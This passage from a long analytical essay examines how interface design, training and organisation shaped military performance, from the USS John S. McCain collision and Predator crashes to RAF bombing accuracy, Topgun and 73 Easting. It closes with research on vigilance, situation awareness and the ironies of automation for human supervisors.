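On 21 August 2017, seventy years after Fitts and Jones published their reports, the crew of the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain lost track of which sailor was steering, and the ship turned across the bow of a tanker in the Singapore Strait. The steering and engines were working throughout. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48.

A year earlier, technicians had replaced the ship's traditional steering controls with touchscreens. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for ProPublica, report that the Navy bought the new system partly to save money, because as few as three sailors could use it to run a bridge that might otherwise hold a dozen. The system's helm and lee helm stations stood next to each other, and either could control the rudders or the propellers.

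In the normal mode, sailors at both stations had to press a button before steering passed from one to the other. In backup manual mode, sailors at any station could take the steering without the other station's agreement, so that those elsewhere in the ship could take over if an attack destroyed the bridge. The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, preferred the backup mode because he no longer trusted the automated functions. The system had raised 63 alerts that month, mostly about steering.

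At about 05:19 Sanchez noticed that the helmsman was struggling to steer and manage the speed at once. He ordered the lee helm to take over the speed. The US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* give the sequence that followed:

| Time | Change of control | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 05:20:39 | The lee helm takes the steering by mistake | The rudders centre and the ship starts to drift left |
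| 05:20:47 | The lee helm takes the port propeller | The helm still has the starboard one |
| 05:22:04 | The lee helm takes the starboard propeller | The two throttles are no longer linked |
| 05:22:07 | The lee helm slows the port propeller only | The ship turns left faster |
| 05:23:01 | A station at the stern takes the steering | |
| 05:23:16 | The helm takes it back | |
| 05:23:27 | The stern station takes it again | The rudders briefly swing further left |
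| 05:23:58 | | The tanker hits the destroyer |

The helmsman found that his wheel did nothing and reported a loss of steering. His screen showed which station had control, but in a small box with green text only slightly larger than ordinary print. Nobody has established who transferred steering control to the lee helm. The sailors involved denied touching anything that could have done it, and investigators who checked the system's logs found no malfunction.

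Pressing a large red button at the helm would have given him the steering back, but he and many of his shipmates thought it would send control to the stern. Because of that belief, at 05:23:16 a sailor on the bridge pressed the button to help the stern station and instead took the steering away from it.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major US transport accidents, found that the touchscreen design on the McCain made the operators' errors more likely. This was one of 27 findings, all listed in PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*. The board noted that a mechanical throttle gives "immediate and tactile feedback", according to Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision*. A sailor who pulls back one of two levers can see and feel that the other has stayed where it was. On the McCain, the throttles stayed mismatched for more than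 a minute, and nobody on the bridge noticed.

Riviera's headline goes further than the board did, though. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as the Navy's poor oversight of the ship, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. Contributing factors include the use of backup manual mode and the crew's loss of *situation awareness*, their grasp of what was happening and what would happen next, but the probable cause statement doesn't mention the touchscreens.

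There is strong evidence that the crew was poorly trained. The chief petty officer who taught them to use the system had himself received 30 minutes to an hour of instruction. Two of the three sailors at the controls were on loan from a cruiser with different equipment. According to *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, Soule's digest of the official reports, sailors could qualify for the watch without ever showing that they could transfer control between stations. The ship's written procedures did not explain how to do it either. The people on the bridge had also averaged only about five hours of rest in the previous 24.

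Better design could have interrupted this chain of events at several points. Physical throttles would have exposed the mismatch, and a prominent indicator showing who had the steering might have ended the emergency within seconds. In a Navy survey after the collision, crews most often asked for physical throttles. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) quotes the admiral in charge of shipbuilding, who called the old arrangement "overly complex". The Navy planned to refit 32 destroyers over about seven years.

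New throttles do not stop steering control from moving to the wrong station, and the Navy has a good reason to let any station take control in battle. A better console would not have fixed the crew's lack of sleep either. Two months before, the destroyer Fitzgerald, which did not have the touchscreen system, had collided with a cargo ship and lost seven sailors. Other destroyers had used the touchscreens for years without a major accident. The design made a collision more likely, but the crew's fatigue and poor preparation seem to have been necessary causes too.

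The Navy first instructed every destroyer with the system to split steering and speed between two sailors, the same split Sanchez had ordered, because an instruction costs less and takes effect sooner than new hardware. In 2018 it also required captains to certify that their crews could transfer control. The seven recommendations in the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* address both hardware and crews. They include a recognised design standard for ships' controls and a test of each sailor's skill in transferring control.

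### Predator ground stations

The Predator is a drone that US Air Force crews flew from consoles on the ground. In the five years to 2005, the Air Force lost 14.2 Predators per 100,000 flying hours, compared with 1.6 A-10 attack aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Lieutenant Colonel Robert Herz, who studied the subject for a doctorate, attributed 71% of Predator accidents between 2003 and 2006 to human factors.

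That share is ordinary for aviation. Estimates for crewed aircraft range from 70% to 80%, according to *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*. The share can also rise while safety improves. Early reports on the Predator's costliest accidents typically cited mechanical trouble and the design of the operators' station. In the three years to 2006, human error was a factor in 80% of such accidents, while the accident rate fell by more than half. In an invented example, ten drones crash per 100,000 hours, and people cause four of the crashes. If engineers then eliminate five of the six mechanical crashes, five crashes remain, four of them caused by people. The human share has doubled from 40% to 80%, although the crews fly exactly as well as before.

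"Human factors" also covers more than "operator error". Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008), in *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data*, classified 95 Predator mishaps and incidents with a scheme that covers supervision and decisions at headquarters as well as slips at the console. A bad menu, a tired pilot and a rushed training course can all count as human factors. Herz himself blamed training, saying the Air Force had sent crews to war with the "bare minimum".

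Tvaryanas, an Air Force physician, was more worried about the operator's station. In Aviation Today's *Input/Output Learning from UAV Mishaps* (2005), he called for a thorough study of it and for interface standards like those for crewed aircraft. In some mishaps, instruments, automation or poor sensory feedback left an operator fixated on one thing. A pilot at a console can't hear the engine falter or feel the aircraft sink, as a pilot on board can, and has to notice both on a screen.

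Console design contributed to a 2006 crash in Arizona, where the US border agency was flying a Predator B, a larger relative of the Predator. *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, by Carrigan, Long and colleagues, traces the accident to a failed display and then a failed transfer of control between two operators' stations. When the pilot's console froze, he moved control to the one beside it. The lever on the first console controlled the engine, but the same lever on the second had been adjusting the camera. When the second console took over the flying, its lever was in the position that cut off the fuel. The checklist required the pilot to match the levers first, but he had not.

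This was a worse version of the B-17's problem, because one lever now had two meanings. A console that could not take control until the levers matched would have prevented this crash whether or not the pilot had read his checklist. Redesign could not have provided the training that Herz found missing, or removed the need for one crew to launch a Predator near the battlefield and hand it to another crew in the United States.

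The station's overall contribution is harder to determine. The Predator and the larger Reaper used the same kind of station, and a comparison of their mishaps found no statistically significant difference in human error. One would expect this result if the station mattered more than the aircraft, but also if both sets of crews had similar training.

### The IVAS headset

Testers of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) could compare the new equipment with the old, which Fitts and Jones could not do. IVAS is a headset based on Microsoft's HoloLens that overlays maps, night vision and the positions of friendly troops on a soldier's view. In 2021 the Army signed a contract for it worth up to about $22 billion over ten years.

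Infantry soldiers field-tested the first version of the headset in 2022. The Pentagon's operational test office reported that in a live-fire exercise, the soldiers hit fewer targets and took longer to engage them with the headset than with their existing equipment. Most had at least one physical symptom, such as headache, eyestrain or nausea. They also complained of poor vision in low light, a narrow field of view and difficulty telling friend from foe.

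This is stronger evidence than an accident investigation can offer, because the same kind of soldier did the same task with and without the device. But the comparison still mixes several causes. The soldiers had used their old equipment for years, so they may have been slower partly because the device was unfamiliar. Practice would fix that, but it would do little for nausea and would not make the display wider.

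Microsoft's later version had better low-light sensors and a slimmer, hinged display that a soldier could flip out of the way. Such changes address weight, comfort and image quality, but they don't settle whether a soldier under fire benefits from having more information in front of the eyes, which depends on the task as much as the optics. In 2025 the defence company Anduril took over the contract from Microsoft. That September the Army ordered prototypes of a successor, called Soldier Borne Mission Command, from Anduril and a smaller firm, Rivet. The programme entered 2026 with these competing prototypes, five years after the Army had signed for a headset it meant to issue widely.

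### Designing the crew and the machine together

The military addresses these problems through *human systems integration*, which means designing a system together with the staffing, training and interfaces its users need. It grew out of work like that of Fitts, whose branch still exists within the Air Force Research Laboratory. In the 1980s the Army added staffing and aptitude through its MANPRINT (manpower and personnel integration) programme.

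These things should be treated together because a saving in one place increases the demands in another. A bridge with fewer sailors needs either simpler controls or better-trained sailors, and the McCain had neither. The Navy's review of its 2017 collisions, which Miller and colleagues quote, found that designers tended to add automation for economic reasons "without considering the effect to operators". The admiral who spoke to USNI News gave a simpler explanation, which was that no Navy specification covered bridge design, so shipbuilders had a large say in it.

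Audits suggest that programme officials often know what good practice is but don't follow it. A team at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, searched more than 4,000 technical documents and 500 GAO reports for weapon programmes that had neglected training. The team reported 26 training gaps, including cases in which officials recognised the right practice but rejected it because of cost, schedule or policy. The programmes were not a random sample, so the count doesn't show how often programmes neglect training.

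Brooks, Ciavarelli and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of System Training Impact for Major Defense Acquisition Programs (MDAPs)*, followed up five programmes in detail. Two had gone to war in a hurry:

- The Army and Marine Corps rushed tall, heavy, mine-resistant trucks to the troops in 2007 and 2008. Crews had some 60 mishaps in about eight months, more than half of them rollovers. Lack of training came up in 60% of the reports on the most serious ones. Simulators for the drivers followed later.
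- Developers of the Husky, a vehicle that detects buried bombs, began work on its training a full year after it had deployed. The training took three years to become fully effective.

Haste is a valid excuse here, because troops were dying from mines and a truck that sometimes rolled over was still better than one that could not survive a blast. Haste doesn't excuse the Patriot missile system, where operator training lagged behind upgrades for more than 20 years. The Army's Future Combat Systems programme, which Brooks and colleagues held up as a model, made training a formal performance requirement from the start. The Army cancelled it in 2009, so nobody found out whether ordinary crews would have done better with it.

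More recent evidence concerns whether users get a say before a design is final. In a public version of a sensitive report from September 2025, GAO examined how the Navy tests its ships and recommended that it consistently involve representatives of the fleet, whose sailors will have to operate the ships. ExecutiveGov reports that the Navy did not agree to this recommendation, though it accepted another and part of a third.

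## How much of the gap comes from training and organisation?

Changing how crews train and work, as the Navy did on its touchscreen destroyers, needs no new hardware. The best evidence of the effect of such changes comes from forces whose results changed while their equipment stayed much the same, or from forces that had similar equipment but different results. Equipment rarely stays the same for long in war, so new hardware usually accounts for some of the improvement.

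### The Butt Report

By 1941 the RAF was bombing Germany mostly at night, and its crews were reporting encouraging results. That summer David Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet secretariat, compared those reports with photographs taken from the bombers. A bomber with a camera dropped a flash bomb along with its load, and the camera photographed the ground lit by the flash. Analysts matched the roads, rivers and coastlines in the picture to a map.

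War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* quotes Butt's main finding for June and July 1941 that, of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target, "only one in three got within five miles". War History Online's *The Butt Report* adds that the photographs covered more than 500 sorties, and that the share fell to one in ten over the Ruhr and one in fifteen at new moon. It gives the overall figure as one in five, which probably counts all aircraft that set out, including those whose crews never claimed to have attacked.

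Even the figure of one in three overstates the bombers' accuracy. Butt's test counted any aircraft that came within five miles of the target, an area of about 78 square miles, so a crew could pass it and still have bombed fields. Senior RAF commanders disputed the statistics, but nobody had better ones.

Poor skill explains only part of this failure. Navigators worked mainly by dead reckoning, calculating their position from speed, heading, time and an estimate of the wind. If the wind estimate is wrong by 15 miles an hour, the bomber is 45 miles off after three hours, and on a dark night over cloud even an expert may not notice. The organisation's failure is clearer, because for almost two years of war the RAF had judged its bombing largely by what crews said at debriefing. As a result, it neither knew how bad the problem was nor had much reason to fix it.

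The remedies came in quick succession. In March 1942 bombers began using Gee, which let a navigator work out the aircraft's position from the timing of radio pulses from stations in England. In August the RAF formed the Pathfinder Force, whose specialist crews flew ahead of the other bombers and marked the target with flares. In December came Oboe, in which two ground stations measured an aircraft's distance and signalled when to release its bombs. Early in 1943 Pathfinders also received H2S, a radar that showed a rough picture of the ground below.

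Neither the Gee navigation aid nor the specialist Pathfinder crews improved bombing much at first. The official Canadian history describes the results of the raids on Essen, Dortmund, Cologne and Hamburg in April 1942, a month after Gee arrived, as "every bit as bad as before". The Pathfinders' first raid, against Flensburg that August, missed the town. In March 1943, however, Pathfinder aircraft using Oboe marked Essen accurately, and the bombers behind them badly damaged the Krupp works, which earlier raids had mostly missed.

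That success should not be divided into a share for Oboe and a share for the Pathfinders, because each depended on the other. Oboe could guide only a few aircraft at a time, so it was of little use to a force of several hundred bombers until some crews were assigned to mark targets for the rest. Those crews needed a way to find the target in the dark. The force's own analysts studied the two together, as the contents of the Royal Air Force's history of its operational research show.

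### Radar off Guadalcanal

Bomber Command needed new equipment, but the US Navy already had what it needed when it fought Japan for Guadalcanal. Its ships carried radar, and the Japanese ships they met at night had almost none. Yet on the night of 8 August 1942, off Savo Island, a Japanese force slipped past the patrols and sank four Allied heavy cruisers.

Most American ships at Savo had older radars, which worked badly close to land. The newer SG set showed surrounding ships and coastline on a round screen, like a map. But Heinz (2025) finds in *SG Radar in the Solomon Islands Campaign* that the first attempts to use radar in the campaign's night battles were disappointing too.

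The battle of 13 November shows why. Haley (2022) recounts in *Radio over Radar* that Rear Admiral Daniel Callaghan knew from reconnaissance aircraft that a bombardment force with two battlecruisers was approaching. The cruiser Helena picked it up on SG radar at more than 27,000 yards. Callaghan's flagship had no SG set, so he had to ask other ships for ranges and bearings by voice radio, on the same channel he was using to give orders. If each force was approaching at 20 knots, the distance closed by about 1,350 yards a minute, which would have given him some 20 minutes to act. He spent them trying to work out where the enemy was from spoken reports that were out of date by the time he heard them. The fleets ran into each other at very short range. Callaghan's ships stopped the bombardment, but he and more than a thousand other Americans died.

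Two nights later the battleship Washington used radar to hit and fatally damage the Japanese battleship Kirishima. Her admiral, Willis Lee, had studied radar closely and understood what it could do. The South Dakota, sailing with her, also had radar but lost electrical power and took many hits. *What the Navy Learned from Guadalcanal* (Utz, Roland and Nasuti, 2018) calls the Navy's performance in the campaign mixed, which seems fair.

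The *combat information centre* was an attempt to give every captain some of Lee's advantage. Earlier, a radar operator telephoned each contact to the bridge, and the captain had to remember them all while fighting the ship. In the new centre, plotters marked every contact on a chart, together with reports from lookouts and other ships. An officer called the evaluator decided what mattered and passed it to the captain, while others sent target data to the guns and torpedoes. Sailors had first called the room "Radar Plot", according to the Navy magazine CIC (1945), and the new name fits its wider purpose of combining information from many sources.

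The Pacific Fleet ordered its ships to set up such centres in late November 1942. The order came too late for the battle of Tassafaronga a few days later, in which American cruisers detected a smaller Japanese force by radar but still lost badly to its torpedoes. At Vella Gulf in August 1943, six American destroyers tracked four Japanese destroyers by radar, sank three with torpedoes and suffered no damage.

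Other things had changed besides the centre. More ships had SG radar by then, American torpedoes were more reliable, and destroyer captains had better tactics. Practice alone could also help. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Guadalcanal Proved Experimentation Works* describes how Rear Admiral Norman Scott, who had watched the defeat at Savo, drilled his ships in a new formation. He won the next night battle, at Cape Esperance in October, before the Navy had any standard centres. Japanese torpedoes also had a far longer range than American officers believed possible, an intelligence failure that a plotting room couldn't correct. Reorganisation probably explains a good part of the improvement, but five battles off Guadalcanal and a few more in 1943 are too few to say how much.

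### Missiles over Vietnam

The guided missiles that American fighters carried in Vietnam had done well in tests. According to War on the Rocks, the fighters fired nearly 600 of them in nearly 360 engagements from June 1965 to September 1968, and about one in ten brought down an aircraft. The fighters shot down two North Vietnamese aircraft for each one they lost in air combat, compared with ten for each loss in Korea.

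The Navy gave the problem to Captain Frank Ault, who had commanded the carrier Coral Sea. According to *The Ault Report* (2010), a short account on an aviation blog, his air wing had lost fifty aircraft in combat, three of them to enemy fighters, and had shot down one. Naval Air Systems Command published his team's findings as the *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969). Ault had hoped to find a few decisive faults but instead found what he called a "jungle of problems". More than 200 people at a symposium that August identified over 200 problems.

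The Sparrow, the Navy's long-range missile, was the worst performer. It homed on radar waves that the fighter's own radar bounced off the target, so the crew had to lock the radar on the target and keep it there until the missile arrived. Before firing, they also had to identify the target, usually by eye, which gave up most of the missile's range, and be inside the firing envelope, the zone of ranges and angles from which the missile could reach its target. The radar and missile then needed 3.8 seconds to settle, and the missile left 1.4 seconds after the pilot squeezed the trigger. In those 5.2 seconds, a MiG turning at 12 degrees a second would change direction by more than 60 degrees and might well leave the envelope.

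The fighter's computer was little help because engineers had set it up for attacks on large bombers flying straight at high altitude. Against a small fighter turning near the ground, pilots judged the envelope by "eyeball and intuition", as Ault's team put it. They also had to look down at cockpit displays while trying to keep the enemy in sight. When experienced pilots from a Navy test squadron flew mock combat on an instrumented range, about half of their simulated shots were outside the envelope.

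Ault's team traced the Sparrow's performance from the factory to combat as a product of separate probabilities, much as the Army later did for the Stinger:

| What has to go right | New missiles in tests | Fleet firings at home | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile and its control system work | 72% | 37% | 34% |
| Missile launches and its motor lights | 98% | 87% | 75% |
| Aircrew fires correctly | 99% | 96% | 68% |
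| Fuse works | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| All of these | 57% | 23% | 13% |

The share of the fall in missile success due to aircrew errors depends on where the comparison starts. Success fell by more than three-quarters between the tests of new missiles and combat, and aircrew errors account for only about a quarter of that fall if each stage is measured by its proportional drop in success. They account for about 60% of the fall between fleet firings at home and combat. If aircrews in Vietnam had fired as correctly as they did at home, the Sparrow would have succeeded about 18% of the time instead of 13%, a useful gain but still a poor success rate.

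The table shows the stage at which shots failed more clearly than it shows why they failed. People contributed to the hardware failures. The control system's built-in tests prompted only a fifth of repairs, and mechanics often searched for faults by trial and error. Ships were short of trained missile crews, and the sailors who handled missiles also handled bombs. "Missiles treated like bombs frequently perform like bombs", Ault's team wrote. Some errors attributed to aircrew were the designers' fault, because they had given pilots no reliable sign that they were inside the envelope.

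Ault's team also found that pilots had too few missiles to practise with. Some squadrons went to war with aircraft that had never fired a missile. The Navy had closed its gunnery training unit in 1960, and knowledge of air combat had faded since. The team asked for two Sparrows and two Sidewinders per F-4 pilot each year, instrumented ranges on both coasts and an advanced fighter weapons school at Miramar, California. Local commanders had already drawn up plans for the school.

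### Did Topgun work?

The school opened in March 1969 and became known as Topgun. Its instructors flew small, agile aircraft that behaved like MiGs. Its students were picked from the fleet's squadrons and went back to teach the other pilots there. A bombing halt had mostly ended air combat over North Vietnam by then, so the training wasn't seriously tested in combat until 1972.

Histories usually put the Navy's kill ratio at about 2.4 to one before the halt and about 12 to one after Topgun. The US Air Force flew the same basic fighter, the F-4, but its ratio stayed near two to one. Its leaders seldom let pilots practise against different types of aircraft because they worried about accidents. They also moved pilots from transports and bombers into fighters to spread combat tours among more of them.

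The comparison is tempting, but the two services differed in other ways:

- *Better missiles.* Navy crews in 1972 relied on versions of the heat-seeking Sidewinder that were better than the Air Force's. This may explain some of the difference between the services. It explains less of the Navy's own improvement, because the Navy already had a good Sidewinder before 1968, although a later version let pilots aim its seeker more easily.
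- *Different opponents.* Air Force fighters flew deeper inland, where ground controllers could guide fast MiG-21s into attacks from behind. The Navy more often fought near the coast, met more of the older MiG-17s and had radar warning from a ship offshore. Skill in a turning fight is little use to a pilot who never sees the attacker.
- *Small numbers.* The Navy's later ratio rests on about two dozen victories and only two or so losses. Two more losses would have cut it to about six to one.

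Ault's figures imply that flawless firing by aircrews would have raised the Sparrow's success rate by less than half, so better firing alone could not have multiplied the kill ratio by five. If training did produce much of the change, it must also have helped pilots reach a firing position, choose the Sidewinder when it suited the shot and avoid being shot down. This is plausible, since Topgun taught all three. The Air Force was persuaded enough to start its own realistic exercises, Red Flag, in 1975. Training probably deserves a large part of the credit, but the 12-to-one ratio does not measure its contribution.

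### Biddle's argument about skill and technology

Vietnam suggests that poor preparation can waste an advanced weapon. The political scientist Stephen Biddle goes further and argues that advances in weapons increase the value of skill. His *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) tries to explain why the American-led coalition lost so few people in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition lost 240 of its 795,000 troops, a rate of fewer than one in 3,000 and less than a tenth of Israel's in 1967.

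Biddle doubts that technology alone can explain this. US Marines in 1960s tanks without thermal sights, which show heat through darkness and dust, lost fewer tanks than the Army did in its modern M1A1s. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, visiting units with M1A1s usually lost mock battles to a resident force that simulated Soviet-made T-72s. Knowing the ground helped the residents, but they plainly got much more out of the inferior tank than the Iraqis did.

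Differences in skill had existed in earlier wars without producing losses this low. Biddle attributes the low losses to a new combination of unequal skill and modern weapons, which let a skilled attacker exploit mistakes that an army might have survived in earlier wars.

The main test case is the battle of 73 Easting on 26 February 1991, when the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment came out of a sandstorm and met a brigade of Iraq's Republican Guard. One American troop, with 9 tanks and 12 Bradley fighting vehicles, destroyed 37 T-72s and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the battle the Iraqis had lost 113 armoured vehicles. Iraqi fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one American, and investigators attributed a second vehicle loss to friendly fire. American crews hit with 85% of their shots, better than the peacetime standard, so there was no sign of a usability gap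 in gunnery.

The Iraqis made two mistakes that a computer model could remove. They had put their vehicles behind piles of sand instead of digging them into the ground, and the piles showed where the vehicles were and did not stop shells. Their forward posts also gave no warning. Weeks of air attack had taught crews to shelter outside their vehicles, so without a warning many tanks were probably empty when the Americans opened fire.

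The Institute for Defense Analyses and the Army had rebuilt the battle in a simulation. Biddle changed the Iraqis' mistakes, the Americans' technology and the Americans' formation:

| Iraqi vehicles | Iraqi warning | US thermal sights | US control of the air | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind sand | None | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Behind sand | In time | Yes | Yes | About 2 |
| Dug in | None | Yes | Yes | 5 |
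| Dug in | In time | Yes | Yes | Almost 50 |
| Behind sand | None | No | Yes | 16 |
| Behind sand | In time | No | Yes | 39 |
| Behind sand | None | No | No | 40 |
| Behind sand | None | Yes, but in a strung-out formation | Yes | More than 25 |

In the simulation, the effect of a timely warning to the Iraqis depended on the Americans' sights. The warning made almost no difference to American losses when they had thermal sights, but without them they lost 23 more vehicles. Against the full range of American technology, warning the Iraqi crews or digging in their tanks properly made little difference alone, because the remaining mistake was enough to lose the battle. When the Iraqis did both, the Americans lost more than 70% of their vehicles, because the dug-in tanks stayed hidden from thermal sights until they rose to fire, and the warned crews were already inside them.

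The last row comes closest to measuring the usability gap, because it changes only how well the Americans use their equipment. A badly trained unit that arrived a few vehicles at a time would have suffered more than ten times the losses with the same tanks against the same careless enemy.

### Was the result overdetermined?

The political scientist Daryl Press replied that either the coalition's skill or its technology would have been enough on its own. *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (Biddle 1997) sets out his two main examples. At Burqan, Marines with older equipment repelled an Iraqi counterattack without loss, which suggested that skill was sufficient. At Wadi al-Batin, Iraqi tanks fired at M1A1s from close range and could not penetrate their armour, so more skilled Iraqi soldiers might have made no difference.

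Biddle answers that Burqan was mostly a defensive battle, and defenders have often repelled clumsy attacks with few losses, whereas most of the war's fighting consisted of attacks on prepared positions. At Wadi al-Batin, at least 76 T-72s scored only four to eleven hits in total, which is poor shooting. Some of those hits struck the thinner side and rear armour of M1A1s and knocked out four of them. A better-trained enemy would have tried for more shots from the side.

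Press and Biddle also disagree about what needs explaining. Press asks why the coalition won so easily, and there is a strong case that it had more advantages than it needed to do so. Biddle asks why its losses were only a tenth of those in earlier lopsided victories, a level that neither advantage had achieved alone. But even in Biddle's model, an Iraqi army that fixed one of its mistakes would still have been destroyed. The result would therefore have been much the same over a wide range of Iraqi skill, which brings his view closer to Press's.

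Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts objected that Biddle generalised from a computer model of one short battle. Biddle pointed out that the simulations take up only eight of the article's 40 pages and that other evidence supports the argument. The objection still has some force, because the simulation's results depend on its assumptions about sights, armour and visibility. It also assumes that Iraqi soldiers fought as well as Americans apart from the mistakes written into it, when real Iraqi soldiers made many others. The almost 50 losses are therefore for a hypothetical army with American skill and Iraqi tanks, which Iraq could not have produced with a few months' training.

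Thomas Keaney, another critic, put more weight on air power. Press disagreed with Keaney too, arguing in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War* that air power was "neither sufficient nor necessary" for the victory. So the dispute is mostly about how much each advantage contributed. The evidence for Biddle's central claim is strong enough to take seriously, but the exact size of the interaction comes from a model.

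### How long did these gaps last?

The figures in the table measure different things, so the sizes are not comparable across rows. The times run from the first use in war.

| Case | Size of the gap | Main remedy | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAF night bombing | One in three attacking aircraft came within five miles; much of this was equipment | Radio aids, with specialist crews to mark targets | 2 years to measure it, 1½ more to improve |
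| US Navy radar at night | No single measure; four Allied cruisers sunk in the worst defeat | Combat information centres, drills and new tactics | About 1 year |
| US Navy air-to-air missiles | Sparrow success of 23% at home and 13% in combat | Topgun, more practice and better missiles | 3½ years to diagnose it, about 3½ more to show results |
| US Air Force air-to-air combat | Kill ratio near two to one, against ten to one for US fighters in Korea | Realistic exercises from 1975 | About 10 years to change training |
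| US Army at 73 Easting | None visible; in simulation, poor formation raises losses from 2 vehicles to over 25 | Training before the war | None needed during it |

The speed of the remedy depended heavily on how visible the failure was. The defeat at Savo was obvious, and Scott began drilling his ships within weeks. Bomber crews could miss a town in the dark and think they had hit it, and the RAF believed them until Butt examined the photographs. The Navy knew its missiles were missing over Vietnam, but earlier reviews had each looked at one part of the system, and the Navy largely failed to carry out their recommendations.

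Even obvious failure did not always make an air force change. Bohn finds that the German air force ignored written flying procedures throughout the Second World War, although its new pilots averaged well over one accident each per year. American bomber generals had a reason to change besides their losses. They wanted independence from the Army and feared they would lose their case for it if the bombing campaign failed.

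## What changes when the operator becomes a supervisor?

The fighter pilots over Vietnam and the tank crews at 73 Easting aimed and fired their own weapons, so practice made them better at it. A supervisor mostly watches a machine do these things. People have trouble with this work for four main reasons: their attention fades, they lose track of the situation, their skills decay, and they rely on the machine when they shouldn't.

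### Watching for rare signals

During the Second World War, British airmen flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching a radar screen for the blip of a German submarine. They were well trained and had every reason to pay attention, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The RAF asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

Mackworth imitated the job with his Clock Test. A pointer moved around a dial in small, regular steps and occasionally took a double step, which the volunteer had to report. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detections fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. In many other tasks, later experimenters found the same *vigilance decrement*, a fall in the detection of rare signals as a watch goes on. Usually at least half of the fall came in the first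 15 minutes.

Mackworth could reduce or remove the decrement by interrupting the volunteers with a telephone call, giving them a half-hour break or telling them how well they were doing. According to the review *The vigilance decrement* (2025), urging them to pay special attention had no effect. In a 1958 experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes removed much of the decline. Scheduling breaks can therefore help a watchkeeper more than urging them to concentrate.

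Psychologists still disagree about why detections fall. Watchers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may start to demand stronger evidence before they report one. If they only become more cautious, their false reports should fall along with their correct ones. That happened in a 1969 experiment by Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun, whose volunteers looked for a slightly larger disc in a row of six. But an earlier study with a version of the clock found that watchers did become worse at telling signals from the background. Watchers may also stop looking for a while, which would resemble a mixture of the two changes.

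The remedy depends on the explanation. Someone who has become cautious because signals are rare may need more practice signals, while someone whose perception has dulled needs rest.

The vigilance decrement doesn't always appear. In some experiments, people who monitored between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours showed little or no decline, though they missed many signals throughout. Rarity is a more general problem, because people miss a larger share of rare signals than of common ones and are slower to detect the ones they catch. A supervisor most needs to catch the machine's serious errors, which engineers work hard to make rare. The experiments behind the best-known decrement curves used about 30 signals an hour, while a good automated weapon might go for weeks without a serious error.

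### Taking over after a failure

Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into noticing what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. A supervisor who is awake and watching the screen can notice a change without understanding it or predicting what will follow.

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task. Volunteers chose routes with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists. The program only advised some volunteers but made the whole decision for others. Then it failed, and the volunteers had to choose for themselves. Those who had relied on more automation tended to take longer to decide. They had noticed about as much as the others but understood it less well. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the main cause was the change from making decisions to watching the program make them.

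A few extra seconds matter little to a driver but could use up all the time available to an air-defence crew. The experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show how long the delay would be with a real weapon.

Supervisors can also lose track of the situation because they have too much to do. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe an experiment in which operators supervised Tomahawk cruise missiles that flew themselves, and redirected them in flight to new targets. Operators did significantly worse, and knew less about the situation, with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether new targets appeared every four minutes or every two. Studies of air traffic controllers found a similar limit at about 16 aircraft, but the number probably depends on the task, as Cummings and colleagues acknowledge.

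Better displays help only up to a point. In preliminary tests of two displays for assigning missiles to missions, military users said the detailed one gave them too much work. The other showed a graphical summary and narrowed the options, but they felt it left out details they needed to understand the problem. A supervisor needs the summary almost all the time, but also needs the details in the few cases where the summary is wrong.

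### The work that automation leaves behind

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make the human's job harder. Designers automate a task because people are slow or unreliable, but they leave the operator with the parts that are too difficult to automate and expect the operator to take over when the machine fails. Those situations require unusual skill, which people keep through practice, but the machine now does the routine work that used to give operators that practice.

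Suppose an operator handles 5,000 cases a year by hand, and engineers then automate the easiest 99%. The operator now handles only the 50 hardest and gets a hundredth of the practice. If the engineers automate 99.9%, only the five hardest remain. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, even though they seem to need it least.

In *The Human Side of Automation*, a guide for US Army air defenders, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) distinguish three kinds of work: practised actions such as entering a command, decisions that follow a known rule, and problems for which no rule exists. Automation takes over most of the practised actions and many of the rule-based decisions, leaving the operator with the problems that have no rule. They add that the remaining tasks may not form a coherent job. An operator who does a few unrelated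 parts of a process may never learn how the whole works, and so be unable to take it over. Designers sometimes try to keep operators attentive by making them write a log, but people can fill in a log without thinking about what the entries mean.

Bainbridge based her argument largely on industrial plants and did not test it experimentally. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested part of it in 2014 with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand quite well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. The sample was small, but the result is worrying because a supervisor's job is mostly thinking.

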